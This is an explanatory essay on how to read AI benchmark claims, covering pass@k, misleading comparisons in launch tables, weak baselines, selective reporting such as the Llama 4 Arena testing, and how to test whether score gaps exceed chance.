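In competitions, the rules determine how many attempts are fair. The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, allowed 50 submissions per problem in 2024. OpenAI entered a version of o1 that wrote many candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 at random would have scored about 156, so the selection added about 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. OpenAI disclosed the relaxed limit, but a headline with only "gold-medal score" would have hidden that the model was allowed 200 times as many submissions as the human contestants.

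### Having the right answer and finding it

When no checker exists, pass@k can greatly overstate what a user would get. Brown and colleagues measured this by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH. They chose a final answer in three ways: by majority vote, by taking the answer that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rated highest, and by a vote weighted by those ratings.

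| Attempts per problem | At least one right answer | Right answer chosen, best method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

With 10,000 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one right answer to 126 of the 128 problems, but the best selection method picked a right answer for only 53. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 added about 20 problems to the first count and about one to the second. Right answers to the hardest problems were too rare to win a vote, and the reward model was not good enough to spot them.

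The paper is from 2024, so its models and reward model are old. Better selectors have probably narrowed the gap, but McFadyen and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models still lose points when they have to commit to one answer. Even with better models, collecting more votes only makes majority voting settle on the model's most common answer, so it fails on any task where the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

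A near-perfect pass@k can still be useful to benchmark builders. With 10,000 attempts at each grade-school problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct found the listed answer to all but one. The researchers checked that problem and found that the benchmark's answer was wrong.

### Getting it right every time

All the other rules for repeated attempts let successes make up for failures. That suits someone looking for a proof, but a company that lets a model act unsupervised needs to know how often it will fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this question.

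Researchers at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The researchers scored 18 models both on single tries and on whether the models were consistently right across repeated tries and across the variants in a family.

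The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. On the strict measure, which required consistency, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the most lenient measure, which corresponds to pass@4 for a family. The gap between the strict and lenient scores was much wider for weaker models. At least one scored 98.5% or more on the lenient measure and only 18.6% on the strict one.

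Kelly and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail easy questions because they lack the ability or because they don't use it reliably. The 100% score suggests that the best models have the ability but don't use it reliably. The score is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because a model that can't count the mugs reliably may still guess a small number correctly once in a few tries.

The strict score also separates models that look almost identical on single tries. The top five are within about 2 points of each other at pass@1, where the benchmark is close to saturation, but they span 12 points when they have to be consistent. A developer choosing between them for an automated job would learn much more from the strict score.

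The 86% is easily misread as how often models get easy questions right. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the best model, at 92.4%, and says that even this model "fails nearly 8% of the time". That 8% is the share of question families, roughly 10 of the 136, on which the model fell short of full consistency. On a single try, the top five models failed only 2% to 4% of the time.

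The questions are also a harder sample than they appear. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, tested in May and June 2026, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. Leading models are probably more than 86% consistent on easy questions in general, particularly those without pictures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

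A strict score means little without k, because it falls as k rises. The model in the ten-task example scores 34% when all four attempts must be right. If all 64 attempts had to be right, it would score less than 0.1%, while its pass@64 would be nearly 100%.

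## Checking what the new model is compared with

A score means little without another to compare it with, and the company that publishes a chart usually chooses the comparison. xAI's Grok 3 chart compared scores that allowed different numbers of attempts, but a comparison can also be unfair when both scores come from a single attempt. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, point out that people presenting a new model typically choose the competing models, test those models themselves and decide which benchmarks to report. Any of these choices can bias a comparison even when every score is correct.

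### Outdated rivals

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, its table showed the model well ahead of GPT-4. Opus scored 50.45% to GPT-4's 35.7% on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 84.9% to 67% on HumanEval, a coding test. Chan traced the GPT-4 scores to OpenAI's March 2023 launch post. When Opus came out, OpenAI was already offering newer versions called GPT-4 Turbo.

A footnote in Anthropic's report mentioned that researchers at Microsoft had got higher scores from GPT-4, perhaps with better prompts. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found that they had used GPT-4 Turbo with no special prompting. Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks they shared and came close on the rest. The Microsoft team hadn't run GPQA, but Chan reports that Opus was only slightly ahead of Turbo on it, so most of Opus's 15-point lead over GPT-4 came from comparing it with an older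 version.

Chan didn't think the table did much harm, because he had used all of these models and found Opus slightly better than any GPT-4 version. He also thought it reasonable for Anthropic to use OpenAI's published numbers. Companies update their models without announcing it and withdraw old versions, which makes it hard for anyone else to choose the right version to test. A reader can still check which version of a rival model is in the table and whether its developer was selling a newer one at the time.

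### Different prompts, harnesses and tools

In OpenAI's GPT-4o chart, only GPT-4o reasoned step by step, and its MMLU score was 1.5 points higher than it was under its rivals' conditions. Giving every model the same prompt isn't always fair either. Google announced that its 2022 model PaLM outperformed all publicly available models on many language tasks. According to Chan, people now generally consider PaLM worse than OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 for most purposes. One important reason is that step-by-step reasoning improves most models' answers but often made PaLM's worse. A comparison in which both models answer directly therefore leaves out an advantage that GPT-3.5's users had.

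A tester can give all models the same setup or try to get the best result from each. *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), takes the second approach on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long software projects. Grok 4.6 ran in SpaceXAI's own harness, and each rival ran in its developer's harness. Grok scored 31.9%, Claude Opus 5 scored 50.0% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 scored 30.0%. The comparison is useful to customers, who would use those harnesses themselves. It is weaker evidence about the models alone, since changing only the harness has moved scores on another coding benchmark by up to 15%. The choice of harness could explain Grok's lead over Sonnet, but probably not the much larger gap between Grok and Opus.

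Giving tools to only one of the models being compared can matter more than the prompt. In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI's launch table listed its score on Humanity's Last Exam as 26.6%, compared with 13.0% for o3-mini-high and 9.1% for o1. OpenAI stated in a note under the table that only deep research could browse the web and run code. Tools later raised Grok 4's score on the same exam by 13.2 points, close to deep research's 13.6-point lead over o3-mini-high. The table was good evidence that models answer more of these questions with a browser, but weak evidence that deep research's underlying model was better.

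### Unsuitable human baselines

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. To illustrate how journalists spread benchmark results, Branford and Kraft cite a *Forbes* article reporting that the model beat 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar.

In a 2024 paper, Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, checked the percentile reported for GPT-4's bar exam score. The reported figure, about the 90th percentile, came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Martínez estimated that the same score was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers and about the 48th among those who passed.

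A human baseline can also make a model look worse than it is, as on PaperBench, where the human experts had four times as long as the agents.

### Weak baselines in research papers

Researchers who invent a method usually spend months improving it and much less time on the method they compare it with. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from physics. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 papers that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard solver on equations describing fluids, such as air flowing over a wing. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed that machine learning was faster.

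McGreivy and Hakim judged each of those 76 comparisons by two rules. First, both methods must be equally accurate or take equally long, because a standard solver can run much faster at lower accuracy. Second, the standard solver must be efficient for the problem.

A fair comparison of speed measures both methods at the same accuracy. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds to produce a nearly exact answer, and a neural network takes 1 second to produce an answer with an error of 1%. The network looks 100 times faster. But if the standard solver can reach an error of 1% in half a second on a coarser grid, it also becomes 200 times faster than before, and the network is half as fast as the solver at that accuracy.

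Of the 76 papers, 60 broke at least one rule, 2 may have done so, and 14 had a strong baseline. McGreivy and Hakim passed a paper when they were unsure, so the true number with weak baselines could be higher. They also left out a popular technique, the physics-informed neural network, because researchers already knew it was slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. In three of the papers, the abstract used a weaker baseline than the results or the appendix did. The papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains.

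McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten papers with a stronger baseline. In nine cases, the new baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original. It beat the machine-learning method in seven of the ten, and machine learning still won in the other three. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so the same proportion might not hold for all 76.

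Only 4 of the 82 papers reported that machine learning had done worse. McGreivy and Hakim suspect that researchers often don't publish such results. If they are right, even the 14 papers with fair comparisons make the field look more successful than it is.

Language-model research had a similar problem in 2025. Several widely shared papers reported that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for some of its answers, greatly improved reasoning even when the rewards were nearly useless. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven of these papers and found that most gave the original model a much lower score than its developer or independent testers had reported. In several cases, the original model, when tested properly, scored higher than the trained one.

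One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. It reported a score of about 49% before this training, but three other research teams had measured 64.3%, 63.6% and 64.8%. The table shows how the reported gains would shrink with a starting score of 64.3%.

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
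| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | About 78% | About 13.5 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | About 74% | About 9 |
| Random answers | 21.4 | About 70% | About 6 |

Chandak and colleagues suggest that the starting scores may be low because the testers used the wrong answer format, set the limit on output length too low, or chose a different temperature (a setting for how random the model's choice of words is). Software that fails to recognise a correct answer also lowers scores. If training mainly teaches a model to put its answer where the grading software looks for it, the score will rise without any improvement in reasoning.

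The last column of the table assumes that better test settings would help only the untrained model. In the discussion under Chandak and colleagues' LessWrong post, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a reader objected that better settings might add 15 points to the trained model's score too, leaving the gains as large as before. The researchers agreed that someone should test both versions in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models hadn't been released. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false. That seems right, since Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and ran no models.

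In later experiments, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Mirage or Method?*) found that the surprising results appeared mainly when a model was already strong at the kind of task being tested. On harder tasks, the odd reward schemes did little, while ordinary reinforcement learning still worked.

### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can also get a flattering score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If ten versions are equally good, each score will still typically miss the true value by about one standard error through chance, and the highest will usually be well above the true value. For scores that follow a bell curve, the average inflation, measured in standard errors, depends only on the number of versions.

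| Versions tested | Average inflation of the best score, in standard errors |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

With a standard error of 2 points, the best of ten identical versions will score about 3 points too high on average. Going from 1 version to 10 adds 1.54 standard errors to this overestimate, while going from 10 to 100 adds only about one more.

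In practice the versions differ, so the best score partly reflects a better model. If s is the standard error and t is the standard deviation of the versions' true scores, then:

expected lead of the best score over the average = c × √(s² + t²)

share of that lead due to chance = s² ÷ (s² + t²)

Here c is the number from the table. If s and t are both 2 points, the best of ten versions will score about 4.4 points above the average, and half of that lead will be real. Retesting the winner on new questions removes the other half.

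### Llama 4 and the Arena

The best-known dispute about this practice involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. A model 20 points ahead of another should win about 53% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Arena let a few companies test many unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they wanted. The researchers found that Meta had the most, with 43 private models in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, of which 27 were on the main Arena and 16 were on the Arena's separate board for image tasks. Google had 10 private models on the main board between January and March 2025, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

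The researchers counted 27 models in about 5,800 contests they collected from the site, so they may have missed some. But it is unclear how many of the 27 were candidates for the same place on the leaderboard, because Llama 4 was a family of models and Meta may have been testing several sizes.

Nobody outside Meta and the Arena could calculate how much Meta gained, because the private scores were never published. Singh and colleagues instead ran a small experiment in which they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, so two identical models could easily score 17 points apart by chance. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and publishing only the best score from 27 identical models would add about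 21 points on average.

The researchers also simulated a family of models that differed in quality, but they report two incompatible results. In the summary at the start of that part of the paper, they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but in the main text they report a gain of about 50 from testing 20. These results conflict because testing more variants can't reduce the gain. The lower figure fits their other experiment better. They entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of 38 points. Two random variants should differ by about 30 points on average if 20 variants add 50 points, and by about 73 if 10 variants add 100, though a single pair is weak evidence.

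Most of a 50-point gain would be real in the sense that it reflected answers voters did prefer. For a gain that large, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a standard error of 11 would account for only about a sixth of the variance. Chance would therefore contribute roughly 8 of the 50 points. That contribution also shrinks if the chosen model keeps collecting votes after its release. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and then gets 12,000 new ones, only a fifth of the original inflation remains.

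The comparison is still unfair to a company that enters one model, and pleasing Arena voters is a narrower skill than being useful. For example, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a high Arena score from an experimental version tuned for conversation, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

Private testing also gives a company more prompts from the Arena's users to train on. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, they trained a model on different mixtures of data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when 70% of the data came from the Arena. The Arena data did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

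Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had its own models on the Arena. They disclosed this and credited the Arena's organisers with running a valuable service under heavy demands. They recommended that the Arena publish every score, including for private variants, and limit each company to about three private variants at a time. Publishing every score would let readers correct for the selection.

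### Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results

The same arithmetic applies to a company that tests one model on many benchmarks. Suppose two models are equally good and chance decides which does better on each of 13 benchmarks. Each model has an 87% chance of leading on at least five, which would let its developer publish a table of five benchmarks with its model ahead on all of them. Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.1, which showed the model leading on all seven benchmarks, omitted five on which it trailed.

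By contrast, SpaceXAI's full table for the launch of Grok 4.6 on August 12, 2026 has ten benchmarks, with the best score for each in bold. Rivals lead on seven, Fable 5 on five and GPT-5.6 Sol on two. The table below adds the scores of Claude Opus 5, which SpaceXAI left out although Anthropic had released it in July.

| Benchmark | Grok 4.6 | Best rival in SpaceXAI's table | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
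| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 62 (Fable 5) | 63 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 1753 | 1741 (Fable 5) | 1849 |
| CursorBench 3.2 (coding) | 69.9% | 70.5% (Fable 5) | Below 70.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 65.9% | 73% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 74.0% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (coding) | 61.3% | 63.6% (Fable 5) | 63.6% |
| APEX-Agents (professional work) | 57.5% | 59.2% (Fable 5) | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command line) | 26.0% | 34.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 43.5% |
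| APEX-SWE (software engineering) | 56.4% | 58.8% (Fable 5) | 63.7% |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 1577 | 1574 (Fable 5) | 1715 |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 15.8% | 11.3% (Fable 5) | 11.7% |

The index score for Opus 5 comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the others come from SpaceXAI's model card. The card doesn't give an exact CursorBench score for Opus 5, but it reports that Grok's best score, 70.8%, was higher than every other model's. With Opus 5 included, Grok leads on one benchmark instead of three. Two of the three leads were tiny even without Opus 5. On the scales that GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase use, a 12-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons, and a 3-point lead to winning 50.4%.

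Whether readers saw a comparison with Opus 5 depended partly on which document they read. The model card, in a revision dated five days after the launch, shows Opus 5 beating Grok in many of its charts. SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), also departs from the usual pattern of putting favourable results at the top of the page. Grok leads the chosen rivals on only one of the five benchmarks in the post's opening charts, GDPval-AA. The charts leave out Terminal-Bench, where Grok did worst against those rivals, but also Harvey LAB, where it had its clearest win.

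SpaceXAI compared Grok's scores at "high" effort with its rivals' scores at "max", which put Grok at a disadvantage. At "xhigh", the next setting up, Grok's CursorBench score rose from 69.9% to 70.8%, enough to pass Fable 5. If SpaceXAI had used that score, rivals would have led on six rows instead of seven.

The launch table appears to contain a mistake. It lists Fable 5 at 63.6% on FrontierCode, but the model card lists Fable 5 at 64.9% and Opus 5 at 63.6%, so someone may have copied the score from the wrong line. Grok and Fable 5 rank in the same order with either score.

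The larger distortions came when other people summarised the table. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), a blog post published the next day, quotes Elon Musk calling Grok 4.6 "objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost". The post objects that combining the three requires deciding how much each one matters. Grok does well on price, since running Artificial Analysis' index cost about a third as much with Grok as with Opus 5, but a buyer who cares most about capability would still choose Opus 5. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, claimed in the headline of *SpaceXAI新“杀器”* that Grok had beaten GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 in tests of agents. The article supported this with the GDPval-AA scores, on which Grok led both.

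### How often developers inflate their scores

Despite these cases, the available checks don't suggest that published scores are generally too high. In Epoch AI's comparison of reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own, chance could explain the gaps for all eight models. Five of the models are listed below. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the developer's score and Epoch AI's reflect the same ability. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

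| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 0.59 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 0.95 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 0.32 |

The score for Mistral Large came from an outside tester because Mistral hadn't published one. For the seven models whose developers published scores, the reported figure is 1.1 points higher on average, with a standard error of about 1 point. The results are therefore compatible with an average inflation of anywhere from zero to about 3 points.

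The check covers only one benchmark. It also includes only one model from each developer, so it leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its 10-point gap. GPQA is a multiple-choice test that outsiders can easily rerun. Developers have more freedom on agent benchmarks, where the harness and budget can change the score a great deal.

A second check tested for selective reporting across many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI model one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty number. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the predicted score rises along an S-curve as capability increases.

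If developers tune their models for the benchmarks they advertise, or report only their good results, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues used benchmarks created since 2024 to estimate each model's capability twice, once from nine that at least one major developer had reported and once from ten that none had. The estimates from the advertised benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress at the pace the researchers measured.

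To test whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random and measured the gap each time. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale. The gap is not statistically significant, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect. Even a real gap wouldn't prove selective reporting, since developers may advertise the skills they have worked hardest to improve.

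Ho and colleagues also found that the choice of benchmark can favour one company over another even when neither has tuned its models to the test. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Anthropic could truthfully advertise its SWE-bench Verified scores and Google its GeoBench scores, and both would pass a check like Epoch AI's. The GPT-4 scores in Anthropic's table for Claude 3 would also pass, since they were accurate, but they came from a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

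## Testing whether a difference exceeds chance

A fair comparison can still rank two models in the wrong order, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions and a model's answers vary from run to run. With a calculator and the table of scores published at a model's launch, a reader can often check whether a gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

### The standard error of a score

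When every answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error depends on the share of correct answers, p, and the number of questions, n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model scores 85% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error of its score is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 198), or about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 80% to 90%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time.

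For a gap between two models, the reader combines their standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

When two models score near 85% on GPQA Diamond, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 3.6 points. The scores must therefore differ by about 7 points (1.96 × 3.6) to be statistically distinguishable at the 95% level.

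| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Standard error | Gap needed between two models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | 30 | 80% | 7.3 points | 20 points |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict score | 108 | 42% | 4.7 | 13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 85% | 2.5 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 75% | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 65% | 0.7 | 1.9 |

On AIME, a gap of 20 points is six questions. The table assumes a single run per model.

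GPT-5's 5.8-point lead over o3 on SWE-bench Verified just passes the test, since the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points with 477 tasks each. Its 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 was about a seventh of a standard error, far too small to show which model was better. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had also run only 477 tasks for o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. This makes the suspicion that OpenAI dropped 23 tasks to take first place look weaker.

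The formula works badly on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it usually makes error bars much too small below a few hundred questions. The problem is easy to see when scores are near 100%. A model that gets 29 of 30 questions right has a standard error of 3.3 points, which gives an impossible range of 90% to 103%. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, gives 83% to 99% for the same score. If the model gets all 30 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

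### Noise from questions and noise from runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide by a researcher at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that nobody has written down. The variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, then has two parts:

variance = (V_questions + V_runs ÷ K) ÷ n

V_questions is how much the model's chance of success varies between questions. V_runs is how much its result on the same question varies between attempts, and K is the number of attempts per question. Extra attempts reduce only V_runs ÷ K.

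In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, which makes V_questions 1/12 and V_runs 1/6. Two attempts per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds. On a 30-question exam, the standard error would be 9.1 points with one attempt per question and would stay above 5.3 however many attempts were added.

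Noise from the choice of questions matters when a claim extends beyond the questions tested. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Enough runs on 30 competition problems can show that a model is better at those problems, but showing that it is better at competition mathematics in general takes more problems.

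Some testers try to remove run-to-run noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the remaining noise worse. On a true/false question, a model that had been right 60% of the time would always be right, and one that had been right 40% of the time would always be wrong. In the example with evenly spread chances, V_questions would triple.

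### Comparing two models question by question

A tester who has both models' answers to the same questions can use a better test than one that combines their two standard errors. Suppose models A and B each answer the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond once.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 155 | 15 | 170 |
| A wrong | 5 | 23 | 28 |
| Total | 160 | 38 | 198 |

A scores 85.9% and B scores 80.8%, a gap of 5.1 points. The unpaired test needs 7.3 points here, so it can't rule out chance. But the models had the same result on 178 questions, and only the other 20 affect the gap. If b is the number that only A got right and c the number that only B got right, then:

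paired standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

With b = 15 and c = 5, this is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.7 to 9.4 points and excludes zero. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin flip, and 20 coin flips split 15 to 5 or more unevenly about 4% of the time.

The totals alone can't show whether the difference exceeds chance. If A had been the only one right on 30 questions and B on 20, each model's score would be unchanged, but the paired standard error would be 3.6 points and the interval would include zero.

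Pairing helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. If two models' results have equal variance and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example has a correlation of 0.5 but reduces the variance by only a third, which appears to be an arithmetic slip. It carries over into the paper's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. To detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time, with no run-to-run noise, the example needs about 730 questions instead of the 969 in the paper. Corrected in the same way, the smallest gap a tester could reliably detect with 198 questions falls from 12.9 points with one run per model to 6.8 with ten. (The paper has 13.2 and 7.5.)

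Launch tables almost never include question-by-question results, so readers usually have to use the unpaired test. It is normally more cautious than the paired test, so a gap that passes it would probably pass the paired test too. A gap that fails the unpaired test might still be real.

### Related questions

Both tests assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of its questions wrong. Miller measured the effect using Anthropic models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The score's standard error was 0.44 points by the usual formula and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error.

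Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that uses templates to make many versions of each grade-school problem. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were ten versions each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

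The effect is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks come from 12 software projects. Taking 40 tasks from two projects, instead of at random, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. The 40 tasks therefore give about as much precision as 26 random ones.

### Random seeds and mathematics scores

In early 2025, many researchers reported that extra training had made small open models much better at mathematics, often citing AIME scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) checked how much of such gains chance could explain. They ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, the 40-question AMC 2023 and MATH-500, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices.

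Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the seed moved scores by 5 to 15 points, with the largest swings on the two small exams. They call these figures standard deviations, but no standard deviation in their main results table is above 9 points, so the figures probably describe the range between runs. Moving a model to different hardware also changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on exams this small.

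They then retested published models, all with the same software, using ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for larger tests. The table shows some of the models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The ± figures are standard deviations across individual runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
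| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other tests, but these gains disappeared in an evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The researchers judged that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly. FastCuRL did better on AIME 2024, but they didn't consider its gain on AIME 2025 significant.

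Reinforcement learning did give significant gains when it started from Qwen's base models. For example, the Oat-Zero method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Training on worked solutions from larger models did best. With this method, OpenThinker raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025.

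The study may be too strict about some of the gains it classes as not significant. One of its charts compares averages over several runs with the spread of single runs, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. STILL-3's gain of 6 points on AIME 2024 is classed as not significant, though by the study's own figures it is about 2.6 standard errors of run-to-run noise. On AIME 2025, STILL-3 gained only 1.7 points, which run-to-run noise could easily explain. Ten runs were therefore enough to show an improvement on one set of 30 problems, but not to show that it would carry over to the next set.

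### Repeated runs of agents

Agents take many steps, and a small difference in an early step can change the later ones. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination and temperature setting. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. In two runs at zero temperature, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then diverged. It searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place in one run, and searched the whole folder and solved the task in the other.

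The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. With that much noise, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement requires about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement requires 36. These run counts account only for the noise between runs on the same 500 tasks. For one agent that scored 34.4%, the total standard error of a single run is 2.1 points, and run-to-run noise accounts for about half of the variance. Even with unlimited runs, the estimate of that agent's score on new tasks of the same kind would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

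Other agent benchmarks are much noisier. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports scores for the same agent tested four or five times on each of several benchmarks. The standard deviation was 4.5 points on the least variable benchmark, 14.5 on TerminalBench and 20.8 on PinchBench. Results on individual tasks can also vary when the total score is stable. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one model had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index, yet the model passed 16 of the 32 scenarios in some runs and failed them in others. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 now requires at least five public trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

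A difference between two models can be well established and still be easy to miss in a single run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Over about 300 runs, a larger model beat a smaller one by 7.1 standard errors, but if each model were run only once, the smaller one would win 28% of the time. The differences between agents were even smaller, and the researchers estimated that confirming them would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

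### Reading the error bars on a chart

Error bars are becoming more common in launch charts, but Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that AI companies mostly draw them one standard error in each direction, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. Doubling its length gives roughly a 95% interval.

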